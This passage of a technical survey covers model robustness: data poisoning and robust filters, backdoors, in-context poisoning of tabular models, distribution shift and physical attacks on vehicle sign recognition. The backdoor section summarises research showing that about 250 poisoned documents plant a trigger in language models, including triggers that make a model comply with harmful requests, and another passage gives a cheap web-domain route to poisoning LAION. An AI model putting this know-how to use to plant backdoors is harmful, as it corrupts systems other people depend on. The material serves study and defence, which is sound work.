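If the learner takes the median in each position instead of the average, the planted points lower each weight only from 0.2 to 0.161. All the weights shrink equally, so the error stays at 2.3%. Moving the planted points from 65 units to 65 million would make no difference.

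*Robustness in train and test time*, a set of lecture notes by Vepakomma, explains that this fix gets worse as inputs get longer. Each position's median shifts by a similar small amount, and the total shift grows with the square root of the number of positions. Suppose each input has 10,000 numbers, with a mean of 0.02 in one class and −0.02 in the other. The class means are still 2 units from the origin, and the best error is still 2.3%. But planting 3% of the points again shifts each median by 0.039, from 0.02 to −0.019, which reverses the classifier. Planted points with −1 in every position are enough to do this. They lie 100 units from the origin, about as far as ordinary inputs, so discarding distant points wouldn't remove them.

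The Tukey median avoids this growth. It is a point for which every flat cut through it leaves about half the data on each side, and its error is proportional to ε however many positions there are. Unfortunately, computing it exactly is NP-hard. A practical alternative is a spectral filter, which works as follows:

1. Multiply each input by its label, then find the average and the direction in which the results vary most.
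2. If the variance in that direction is close to what clean data would have (here, 1), accept the average.
3. Otherwise, remove or down-weight the points furthest from the average in that direction, and start again.

In the 10,000-number example, the planted points raise the variance along one line from 1 to about 300. They lie about 99 units from the average on that line, while the clean points lie about 3 units away, so the filter removes the planted points if there is enough data to estimate the variance.

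An attacker who knows about the filter will plant points closer to the clean average, where they do less harm. To add no more than 1 to the variance, the planted 3% must lie within about 6 units of the clean average in any direction, so they can move the average by less than 0.2.

### Resampling and removing points

A learner's output also varies without an attack, because a different sample from P gives a different model. In *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022) distinguish the robustness of a training procedure from that of a fitted model. They measure a procedure's error by averaging over random training sets of a given size as well as over test inputs. An error estimate from a single split into training and test data can depend heavily on that split, so developers often split the data several times and average the results.

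In the 100-number example, the averaging learner has an error of about 9% with 20 clean training points, 3.7% with 100 and 2.4% with 1,000, so the choice of sample hardly matters with 1,000 points.

Stability under removal does not protect against planted points. With plenty of data, removing the 3% of clean points that most favour the right answer lowers the average along the line through the class means from 2 to 1.93, whereas planting 3% took it below zero. Stability is still useful for filters, whose guarantees, as Blanchet and colleagues explain, assume that removing any small share of the clean points barely changes the mean or the variance. A filter can then discard some clean points along with the planted ones without doing much harm.

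### Poisoning real classifiers

The harm varies widely between datasets. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the best known attacks on undefended linear classifiers, adding poisoned points equal to 3% of the clean data. The error rose by less than 4 percentage points for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, by about 9 for telling dogs from fish in photographs, and by more than 30 for the Enron spam dataset.

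Their analysis explains much of this variation. Poisoning does little harm when the classes are far apart, each class has little spread, and the application limits how far out a poisoned point can lie. The Gaussian example behaves the same way. The low figures come from known attacks, though, so a better attack might do more harm.

Removing outliers before training protects against data poisoning on some datasets but not on others. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) reported that, with this defense, classifiers of digits and of dog and fish photographs resisted attack, but 3% poisoned data could still raise the error on IMDB film reviews from 12% to 23%. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) presented three attacks designed to evade a broad range of such filters. All three significantly increased the error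 on the Enron and IMDB data.

Poisoning a training set can be cheap. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, so someone who buys an expired domain can change what later users download. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) gives a cost of about $60 for using this method to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or around 40,000 of its 400 million images.

### Backdoors

A backdoor attack changes both the training data and the test input. The attacker adds a trigger, such as an odd phrase or a small pattern, to some training examples and pairs it with the output they want. The trained model then produces that output when an input contains the trigger. Its accuracy on clean inputs barely changes, so an ordinary test won't reveal the backdoor.

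Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poisoned data it takes to create a backdoor. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The poisoned data was meant to make a model write gibberish whenever a trigger appeared in its input. Each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words).

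The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. This was also true when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

This differs from the averaging learner, for which a fixed number of planted points matters less as clean data are added. A plausible reason is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they provide no counterexamples to the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German.

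### Slightly altered training images

Some poisoning attacks resemble evasion more closely. In a delusive attack, the attacker moves every training input by a small amount and leaves the labels correct. Filters are little use against this attack, because there may be no clean examples to keep.

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved that adversarial training can defend against this. Let P̂ be the altered training distribution and ε the limit on each move. For any model f,

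R(f, P) ≤ adversarial risk of f on P̂, with limit ε

This bound holds because the attacker moved no input by more than ε, so moving them all back is itself a permitted attack on the altered data. The worst permitted attack produces at least as high a loss as that one, so the adversarial risk on the altered data can't be lower than the loss on the clean data.

Suppose an input has one strong number with a mean of 1 in the plus class, and 100 weak ones with means of 0.2. The minus class has the opposite means, and every variance is 1. The best classifier has an error of 1.3%. An attacker who can move each training number by up to 0.4 shifts the weak means from 0.2 to −0.2. A classifier trained on this data in the ordinary way uses the weak numbers as evidence for the wrong class, and its error on clean inputs is 91%. Adversarial training with the same limit produces a classifier that uses only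 the strong number and has an error of 15.9%.

Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. The figures are accuracies on clean test images.

| Change to the training images | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| Towards a wrong class | 15.7% | 17.3% | 84.2% |
| Towards the correct class | 61.4% | 63.4% | 86.7% |
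| One random pattern for each class | 10.1% | 27.6% | 84.6% |

The random patterns were faint and identical for every image in a class. The ordinary network seems to have learned them instead of the objects. Clean test images don't contain these patterns, so the network did no better than guessing among ten classes. Even changes that made the training images easier to classify lowered test accuracy, because the network came to depend on features that the test images lacked.

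The theorem's three main assumptions are that the labels are correct, no input has moved by more than ε, and the defender's limit is at least as large as the attacker's. The bound no longer holds if the defender's limit is too small, and it may be too loose to be useful, though still valid, if the limit is much too large. Planted points 65 units out are far beyond any sensible limit. The bound is also useful only if the adversarial risk is actually low, which PGD can't prove.

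Adversarial training still usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. It also doesn't protect against all poisoning, since Tao and colleagues cite experiments in which it made backdoors stronger.

### Robustness to both at once

An attacker might alter both the training data and the test inputs. *Understanding Simultaneous Train and Test Robustness* (Awasthi, Balakrishnan and Vijayaraghavan, 2022) extends the same reasoning to this case. Let η(r) be the lowest adversarial risk that any available model can reach on clean data with limit r. Suppose the training distribution has moved by up to δ₁ and the test distribution can move by up to δ₂. A developer who minimises adversarial risk on the altered training data, with a limit of δ₁ + δ₂, gets a model whose risk under the test-time attack is at most η(2δ₁ + δ₂).

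The argument uses the triangle inequality twice. Every test distribution the attacker can reach lies within δ₁ + δ₂ of the altered training data, so the developer has prepared for it. Every distribution the developer prepared for lies within 2δ₁ + δ₂ of the clean data, where some model has a risk of at most η(2δ₁ + δ₂).

In the original Gaussian example, if an attacker can change each number by up to 0.05 in training and again at test time, this guarantees an error of at most η(0.15) = 30.9%. With clean training data, the best achievable error under the same test-time attack is η(0.05) = 6.7%. The guarantee is for the worst case, and the actual error could be much lower.

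Awasthi and colleagues don't expect the reverse to hold. For example, in the 100-number problem, an attacker who plants 3% of the training points doesn't harm the median learner, but one who can change each test number by 0.2 still raises its error to 50%. The theorem also doesn't account for sample size or computation. The paper gives efficient algorithms for linear classification, linear regression and estimating a mean, but none for deep networks.

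### Models that read their training examples at test time

An attack on a tabular foundation model can share features of both poisoning and evasion. Developers train these networks in advance, mostly on synthetic tables. To classify a new row, a user supplies it with a set of labelled rows, called the context, and the network processes everything in one pass without changing its parameters. The prediction is g(C, x), where g is the fixed network, C the context and x the new row. An evasion attack changes x. An attack on C changes labelled examples, as poisoning does, but takes effect at test time without further training.

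In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (November 2026), Nassiri, Challa and colleagues compared such attacks on two of these networks, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, using two sets of network traffic records. Each context had 2,000 rows. For the backdoor attack, they inserted a trigger into 10 of those rows by setting some entries to 10 standard deviations above the mean, and labelled the rows "benign". They then put the same trigger into malicious records. TabPFN-2.5 labelled 95.9% of these records benign on the first dataset and 100% on the second, while TabICL labelled 99.7% benign on both. Accuracy on records without the trigger stayed above 99% on the first dataset, even when a fifth of the context was poisoned.

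Attackers with less freedom did much less damage. One attacker could only relabel malicious rows as benign. At the largest budget of 20%, this reduced TabICL's accuracy on the first dataset to 88.2% and TabPFN-2.5's to 98.9%. Another attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows went into the context, and favoured those closest to the opposite class. This had no systematic effect, although other ways of choosing rows might have one.

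The backdoor's trigger, a value 10 standard deviations from the mean, is easy to spot. The researchers also changed records rather than packets, so real traffic might not be able to carry the trigger. The trigger never worked on XGBoost, their conventional comparison model, but they had trained that model on clean data. The comparison therefore can't show whether the new models are easier to poison than conventional ones.

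*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) compared the effect of mislabelled data on two tabular foundation models, TabICL and TabPFN, and on conventional models. The attack replaced one random context row with an exact copy of the row to be classified, but with the wrong label. Across 30 datasets, this reversed an average of 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Three copies reversed 94% and 97%. For conventional models trained on the same data, one copy reversed 98.7% of predictions for a random forest, 52% for CatBoost (another tree-based method) and 1.8% for logistic regression.

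The new models differ in when they can be attacked, not in how easily they are fooled. If the context comes from a live database, an attacker can add a row just before a prediction and delete it afterwards. Other predictions hardly change, so monitoring overall accuracy won't reveal the attack. Alparslan recommends restricting who can write to the database, logging the context behind each prediction and checking the context for copies of the new row. That check caught every planted copy and raised a false alarm for about 2% of ordinary rows, but it would miss a row that was merely similar.

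## Natural shifts away from the training data

A finished model often meets data unlike its training data even when nobody is attacking it. A car trained in a dry city drives through snow, a manufacturer fits a different camera, or a company installs an intrusion detector on a network that its developers never recorded. In the notation used for poisoning, the trained model's expected loss is then

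R(A(P), Q)

where P is the training distribution and Q is the one that the model happens to meet.

Unlike the loss under an evasion attack, this loss involves no maximum over Q, because Q doesn't depend on the model. Snow looks the same whichever neural network the car uses. But Q can lie much further from P than an attacker's limits allow. Snow changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, and a new computer network may carry kinds of traffic absent from the training data.

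Testers can also sample Q, for example by driving through snow and labeling 1,000 images. They can test every model on the same images, whereas an attack needs a new search for each model. If a model gets 80% of the images right, its accuracy on all such images is probably within 2.5 percentage points of that. The result doesn't apply to fog or to a different camera.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

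Researchers classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y changes. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but each input keeps its correct label. Fog changes what a car's camera records, but a pedestrian in fog is still a pedestrian. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, found a network example before they trained any model. Their two collections of flow records had identical columns, but every incoming packet count in one fit in 16 bits, while the other needed 32 bits because it contained much larger connections.

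In label shift, some classes become more common, but the inputs within each class look the same as before. This happens when a car moves from a city with few cyclists to one with many. In Atif and Ali's collections, attacks made up 3.98% of one and 11.95% of the other. If a detector caught 90% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 1% of benign flows, about 79% of its alarms would be real in the first collection and 92% in the second, even though it performs equally well on each class in both.

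In concept shift, the same input has a different correct label. A round sign with the number 50 means 50 miles an hour in Britain and 50 kilometres an hour in France. An example from network traffic is the "time to live" (TTL), a counter in each packet. The sender's operating system sets it to a default, often 64 on Linux and 128 on Windows, and each router along the way lowers it by one. In one of the two collections, different machines generated the benign and the malicious traffic, so a model could tell the two apart by TTL. On another network, the same value shows only what kind of machine sent the packet and from how far away.

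Real shifts often mix the three. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined 172 pairs of distributions from eight tabular datasets. Changes in the relation between inputs and labels were the most common, although most research concerns changes in the inputs alone. When the relation between inputs and labels changes, a developer can't correct for it by making the model less sensitive to its inputs, and usually needs labelled data from the new setting.

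### Distributionally robust optimisation

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model for the worst distribution within a chosen distance r of the training data:

min over θ of [ max over Q within r of P of R(f_θ, Q) ]

Adversarial training is distributionally robust optimization with the infinity-Wasserstein distance. It minimizes the model's maximum expected loss over all distributions within a distance r of the training distribution. If a natural shift leads to a distribution within r, the model's expected loss there can't exceed that maximum. The guarantee doesn't apply to distributions farther away. A larger r covers more shifts, but the maximum may then be too high for the guarantee to be useful.

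Both problems arise in the earlier example with two Gaussian classes and 100 numbers per input. If a new sensor adds 0.3 to every number in both classes, the summing classifier gets 84% of the minus inputs wrong and almost none of the plus inputs, so its error rises from 2.3% to 42%. Its worst-case error of 15.9% for changes of up to 0.1 doesn't apply to this shift, which is larger. A guarantee for changes of up to 0.3 would cover the shift, but no classifier can guarantee an error below 50% for changes that large, because changes of 0.2 are enough to make the classes identical.

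A small sample from the new sensor is far more useful. If the classes are still equally common, the average of 100 unlabelled inputs gives a good estimate of the offset. Subtracting this estimate from the inputs brings the error back to about 2.5%.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derived a bound that shows the trade-off in choosing r. It limits the excess loss, which is how much worse the model does on the new distribution than the best available model would:

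excess loss ≤ L × (distance from the new distribution to the nearest one within r) + penalty(r) + constant

L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as an input moves. If the new distribution is 3 units away, the first term is 3L for ordinary training, 2L for a radius of 1 and zero for a radius of 3. A radius above 3 only increases the penalty.

This is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that DRO will beat ordinary training in a particular case. Li, Mao and colleagues also analysed robust satisficing, in which the developer chooses an acceptable loss and then limits how fast the loss can grow as the data moves away from the training data. DRO did better when they knew the size of the shift but not its direction, while robust satisficing could do better when they knew the direction but greatly underestimated the size. Their experiments were about ordering stock, not neural networks.

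Developers can avoid much of the conservatism of distributionally robust optimization (DRO) if they know what kind of shift to expect. In a Gaussian example in *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024), the radius of the set of distributions that DRO guards against has to grow in proportion to the shift, and the DRO solution becomes increasingly conservative. A method that uses the known structure of the shift becomes less conservative as the shift grows.

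DRO has a weak practical record so far. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 45 methods, including DRO and ordinary training, and found that the robust methods did no better than the others on natural shifts. The type of model and its tuning mattered more than DRO's distance measure or radius.

A distance that suits the expected shift can make a guarantee more useful. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, measured distance by the amount of recolouring needed to turn one image into another. A change in brightness can then count as small even if it alters every pixel a lot. Their model recolours each image at random before classifying it. If the random amount has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, a shift of average size ε can change the expected accuracy by at most

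2Φ(ε / 2σ) − 1

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.1 can lower accuracy by at most 8 percentage points, but a shift of 1 can lower it by up to 68. A model with 80% accuracy would then have a guarantee of only 12%, close to guessing among ten classes. The certificate covers natural and adversarial recolouring alike. It doesn't cover a shift that recolouring can't produce, such as a new type of vehicle.

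*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* proposes learning the possible changes from data. A generative model learns to reproduce a natural condition, and the classifier then trains on the most harmful versions of each image that the model can produce. The same generative model worked on several datasets without retraining, and the resulting classifiers also handled stronger variation than they were trained on. However, developers must still know which conditions to model.

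### Does one kind of robustness bring the other?

Networks that are more accurate on ordinary test images are usually more accurate on shifted ones too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) therefore measures "effective robustness", how far a network's accuracy on shifted images exceeds the accuracy predicted from its score on ordinary ones. For example, if standard networks that score 75% on ordinary images typically score 63% on shifted ones, a network that scores 75% and 66% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

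"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. The synthetic shifts altered existing images, for instance with noise, simulated fog or an attack. The natural shifts used unaltered photographs, such as those in ImageNetV2, a test set made by repeating the original ImageNet collection process. Effective robustness is accuracy on shifted data beyond what a network's accuracy on the original test set predicts. Among networks with special training or extra data, robustness to PGD attacks had almost no correlation (−0.05) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Robustness to noise, blur and similar corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with it.

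Adversarial training did help with neighbouring video frames, where the score depended on the worst of several nearly identical images. Effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. But adversarially trained networks start from lower clean accuracy, and those with the common ResNet-50 architecture were still 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on the worst frames than their ordinary counterpart. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, one adversarially trained network scored 5.7 points higher than its ordinary counterpart.

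Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only method that helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were mostly small. In the best case on ImageNetV2, accuracy dropped by 7.5 points instead of 8.6. One network trained on 300 million images had no effective robustness. These networks all date from 2020 or earlier, so the figures don't show how current ones would perform.

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks stay robust to attacks when the images also differ from the training data. They evaluated 706 networks on new test sets and on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog. Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 27 points for ImageNet at 4/255. The table gives results for four CIFAR-10 networks.

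| Network and training | Clean accuracy, familiar images | Clean accuracy, shifted images | Robust accuracy, familiar images | Robust accuracy, shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, adversarial training with generated images | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| CARD-Deck, training against corruptions | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
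| PLAT, training against corruptions | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

CARD-Deck had the best clean accuracy on shifted images but almost no resistance to attack. Someone who tested only for natural shift would choose CARD-Deck over the WideResNet, but CARD-Deck is a bad choice if anyone attacks the system.

*OODRobustBench* found that robust accuracy on shifted images rose roughly linearly with robust accuracy on familiar ones. If that trend continued, a network with perfect robust accuracy on familiar images would still reach only about 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 images and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. The best CIFAR-10 network in the study had about 71% robust accuracy on familiar images, so these estimates extrapolate far beyond the data. New training methods could also change the trend, and a few in the study did better than it predicts.

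### Spurious features

Adversarial training can even make natural shifts more harmful. A spurious feature, such as a lake behind a water bird, predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Suppose a linear model has one core feature and one spurious feature, which always have equal values in training. Weights of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) then give the same scores on the training data. An attacker who can change the input by at most ε in L2 norm can move the score by ε with the first weights but by only 0.71ε with the second. Adversarial training therefore favours the second, and half of the score becomes unreliable once the background changes. Under an L-infinity limit of ε, the attacker can move either score by ε, so using the spurious feature does not improve robustness unless its values are larger than those of the core feature.

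*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) analyses this effect in linear regression and then tests 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks. The networks did worse than their clean accuracy would suggest on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and settings, but not on blurred or noisy images, which keep their usual backgrounds. In another test, on pictures of birds pasted onto land or water, an unusual background lowered accuracy more for all ten networks trained against L2 attacks than for ordinary networks. The same was true of six of the ten trained against L-infinity attacks.

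Adversarial training can also reduce a model's reliance on a spurious feature. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found that training on L-infinity perturbations could do this if the feature was only moderately correlated with the label. With a strong correlation, the benefit remained if the core feature was easier to learn. L2 perturbations brought no consistent benefit. The experiments used linear models and synthetic inputs of two numbers. In real images, it is hard to measure how easily a network can learn each feature, so developers can't yet use the result to predict what adversarial training will do.

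*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) also reports gains on real data, for models trained on recordings aimed at particular birds and tested on general soundscapes.

### A test of two intrusion detectors

Atif and Ali measured both kinds of robustness on the same two intrusion detectors. One was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. The other was RoBERTa, a language model that they fine-tuned by training under 1% of its parameters. They gave RoBERTa each flow record as text, with the name and value of every entry. Both detectors labeled flows from UNSW-NB15, an Australian dataset, and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a Canadian one, as benign or malicious, using samples with equal numbers of each.

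The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of attacks caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Test | XGBoost | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Train and test on the Australian data | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| Train and test on the Canadian data | 0.978 | 0.975 |
| Train on Australian data, test on Canadian | 0.812 | 0.658 |
| Train on Canadian data, test on Australian | 0.073 | 0.060 |
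| Evasion at strength 0.2, Australian data | 0.619 | 0.968 |
| Evasion at strength 0.5, Australian data | 0.772 | 0.945 |

The XGBoost and RoBERTa detectors scored the same on data similar to their training data. When the test data came from the Canadian network instead of the Australian one, XGBoost led by 15 points. RoBERTa led by 17 points under evasion attacks at strength 0.5.

RoBERTa's score of 0.658 on the Canadian network overstates how well it did, since a detector that flagged every flow would have scored 0.667. RoBERTa flagged 38,780 of 50,000 benign flows, a false positive rate of 0.78. XGBoost caught the same share of attacks, 87%, with a false positive rate of 0.27, which is probably still too high to be useful. If attacks made up 11.95% of the traffic, as in the full Canadian collection, about 70% of XGBoost's alarms would be false.

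When trained on the Canadian data and tested on the Australian data, both detectors caught less than 4% of attacks. Atif and Ali suggest that the models had learned to look for heavy traffic, because most of the Canadian attacks were floods and repeated password guesses, while the Australian ones produced less traffic. They didn't record results by type of attack, so they couldn't check this.

XGBoost's success on the Canadian data depended on which features it could use. Atif and Ali first dropped port numbers and other connection identifiers, then removed more features that might identify the machines instead of the attacks. These are XGBoost's results after training on the Australian data.

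| Features removed | Features left | F1, same network | F1, new network | Attacks missed, new network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTL | 36 | 0.997 | 0.049 | 96.6% |
| TTL and packet lengths | 32 | 0.997 | 0.028 | 98.5% |
| TTL, packet lengths, TCP flags and window sizes | 29 | 0.997 | 0.812 | 12.9% |

Tests on the original network did not show which features would hurt performance on another network. Removing packet lengths even made transfer slightly worse, perhaps because they also carry information useful on both networks.

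Atif and Ali chose the set of 29 features by XGBoost's score on the Canadian data, then used those features for both detectors in all the main tests. This may have favoured XGBoost. A developer with no labelled data from the new network couldn't have chosen features this way and might have ended up with a detector that missed nearly every attack.

For the evasion test, they moved each malicious record x part of the way towards the average benign record:

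changed record = (1 − s) × x + s × average benign record

The strength s ranged from 0 to 1. Packet counts had to stay whole numbers, no value could be negative, and the protocol could not change. Benign records were unchanged, so the false positive rates remained at 0.006 for XGBoost and 0.008 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's high scores therefore can't come from flagging every record. At a strength of 1, every malicious record became nearly the same point, so Atif and Ali disregarded that result.

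XGBoost did worse at a strength of 0.2, where it caught only 45% of attacks, than at 0.5. An attacker limited to 0.5 can also choose 0.2, so XGBoost's F1 against that attacker is at most 0.619. RoBERTa's is at most 0.888, its score at 0.4. By these figures, RoBERTa leads by 27 points instead of 17.

However, the attack moves every record towards the same point without searching for either detector's weaknesses. A better attack could lower both scores and might reverse their order. The researchers also changed records rather than packets, so a real attacker might do less damage.

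Atif and Ali trained RoBERTa once for each condition. A random forest's F1 on the Canadian network ranged from 0.566 to 0.759 over four training runs, so another run of RoBERTa might give a noticeably different result. They also used some of the test flows to choose among saved versions of RoBERTa, which may have slightly raised its scores on familiar data and under evasion. Only RoBERTa received the names of the features, but XGBoost processed about 5,800 times as many flows per second. The study covers only two networks, so it can't show that either type of model generally handles shift or evasion better. It does show that models that tie on familiar data can differ greatly under both.

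### Evasion, changed training data and natural shift compared

| | Evasion attack | Changed training data (poisoning) | Natural shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes the change | An attacker | An attacker | Nobody who aims to defeat the model; causes include weather, a new city or new equipment |
| What changes | Individual test inputs, within the perturbation set | Training inputs, labels or both; for a backdoor, also the test input | The mix of inputs, the frequency of classes or the correct labels |
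| When | After training | Before or during training | After training |
| Knowledge behind the change | Anything from the model's answers to all its parameters | Some or all of the training data, and sometimes the learning algorithm | None; the change doesn't depend on the model |
| Suitable test | Strong attacks adapted to the model, or a certificate | Training on poisoned data, then testing on clean inputs and on any backdoor trigger | Labelled samples from the new setting, with false alarms counted |
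| Main remedies | Adversarial training or certified defences | Control over data sources, filters and robust estimates; adversarial training if the changes are small | More varied training data, removal of features tied to one setting, and correction or retraining with new data |

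## Attacks on the cameras of automated vehicles

To fool a car's camera, an attacker can put stickers on a sign, a pattern on the road or a printed covering on a car. The camera then photographs the result at varying distances and angles and in varying light. Researchers have fooled many laboratory models this way. They have mostly failed to hide traffic signs from commercial vehicles, but have had much more success in making such vehicles recognise false signs.

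### What an attacker can change on a real object

Most of these attacks target object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find and give the box a label and a confidence score. *AdROD* (2026), which proposes a more robust detector, counts an attack as successful if the detector misses an object, gives it the wrong label or puts the box in the wrong place. For traffic signs, researchers mainly study hiding attacks, which make a detector miss a real sign, and appearing attacks, which make it report a sign that isn't there.

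For a sticker, the perturbation set limits where the attacker can change colours but not how much. A printer must be able to reproduce the colours, and fine detail does not help if the camera blurs it from 20 metres away. Researchers therefore confine the pattern to a fixed area and penalise both unprintable colours and large differences between neighbouring points.

The attacker also needs a single pattern that works from many viewpoints. The standard method, called expectation over transformation, looks for the pattern with the highest average loss:

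max over p in P of E [ L(f(t(x, p)), y) ]

P is the set of patterns that the attacker can make, x is the scene, y is the correct output, and t(x, p) is a picture of the scene with pattern p in it, taken at a random distance, angle and brightness. Unlike in the formula for adversarial risk, the maximum is outside the average, because a sticker stays the same as the car approaches. The average loss therefore cannot be higher than it would be if the attacker could redesign the sticker for each view.

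Suppose a detector misses a sign whenever its loss rises by more than 3. A pattern designed for the head-on view might raise the loss by 9 there but by only 1 from each of two oblique angles, for an average of 3.7. A pattern that raises it by 5, 4 and 4 has a higher average, 4.3, and hides the sign from all three angles. But the pattern with the highest average doesn't always hide the sign from the most angles. Rises of 12, 12 and 0 average 8, although the detector still finds the sign from the third angle.

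In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues used these ideas to design posters and stickers that made a detector miss a real stop sign in many frames of a video. Later papers call their attack RP2.

A pattern that succeeds on video may fail from other camera positions. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) built three-dimensional reconstructions of real scenes, placed a fixed pattern in each and rendered it from many positions. In seven scenes, they also photographed the printed pattern. Success rates in the reconstructions were 99.3% consistent with the real ones, compared with 93.5% for the common method of pasting a distorted pattern into a photograph. Pasting could give high success rates for close, oblique positions where the printed pattern almost never worked. Across 87 other scenes, 28 of them from driving data, attacks that succeeded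 from the view used to design them often failed outside a narrow range of views.

An attacker with access to the car can alter the camera instead of the scene. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) points out that a scratch on a lens affects one vehicle wherever it goes, unlike a pattern on a sign, which affects every vehicle that passes.

### Hiding signs from four commercial vehicles

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the security conference NDSS 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether published attacks could hide signs from commercially available cars. They tested four vehicle models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, labelled C1 to C4 to protect the manufacturers. Each car shows the driver the signs it recognises. An attack counted as successful only if the display failed to show the sign when the driver needed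 it, which is before the car passes a stop sign or as it passes a speed limit sign.

The researchers couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they relied on transfer attacks. They recreated three published attacks, RP2, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022), and designed each on two substitute detectors, which gave six set-ups for each type of sign. They drove each car towards each altered sign three times, at 5 miles an hour, on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

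| Car | Sign | Keeps signs in memory | Set-ups that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Two of the 30 combinations hid the sign in all three runs, and the other 28 never did. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks. The attacks also ranked differently than in those papers. RP2 produced one of the two successes despite a reported transfer rate of only 18.9%, while FTE produced none despite a reported rate of 89.8%.

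Three runs are weak evidence about any one combination, since an attack that works half the time will fail three times in a row one time in eight. The 84 failures together are much stronger evidence. If every run had an independent 5% chance of success, 84 failures in a row would happen about 1% of the time.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They count every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands. They therefore assume that each brand uses similar software in all its models.

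### Signs that stay in memory

The success rate may be low partly because many cars store the signs they recognise. Wang, Xie and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory every time and cleared it only when they passed the spot. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one video frame to the next, typically drops an object within three seconds.

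This memory makes real signs harder to hide and false signs easier to create. A hiding attack must work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign, while an appearing attack has to work only once. Let h be the chance of hiding the sign at one moment, and a the chance of making a false sign appear. If there are m independent moments,

hiding success = h^m

appearing success = 1 − (1 − a)^m

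If an attack has an independent 90% chance of success at each of 20 moments, it has only a 12% chance of hiding a sign at all of them, but it is nearly certain to make a false sign appear at least once.

Assuming that the moments are independent exaggerates the difference, because neighbouring frames look alike and an attack that works on one will probably work on the next. If each attack either succeeded at all 20 moments or failed at all 20, both attacks would work 90% of the time.

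The number of moments also depends on speed:

m = d / (v × t)

Here d is the distance from which the car can recognise the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the shortest time the car needs to store a sign. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles an hour, but less than 4 seconds at 30. If t is one second and h is 0.9, hiding the sign works 9% of the time at 5 miles an hour and 68% of the time at 30. The slow test may therefore have made the cars look harder to attack than they would be on a road.

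Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed. C1 had no memory and still resisted all six set-ups, and the only function that any attack defeated was in a car with memory. Some attacks probably failed because the cars' detectors differ from the substitutes.

### Earlier attacks under the new measure

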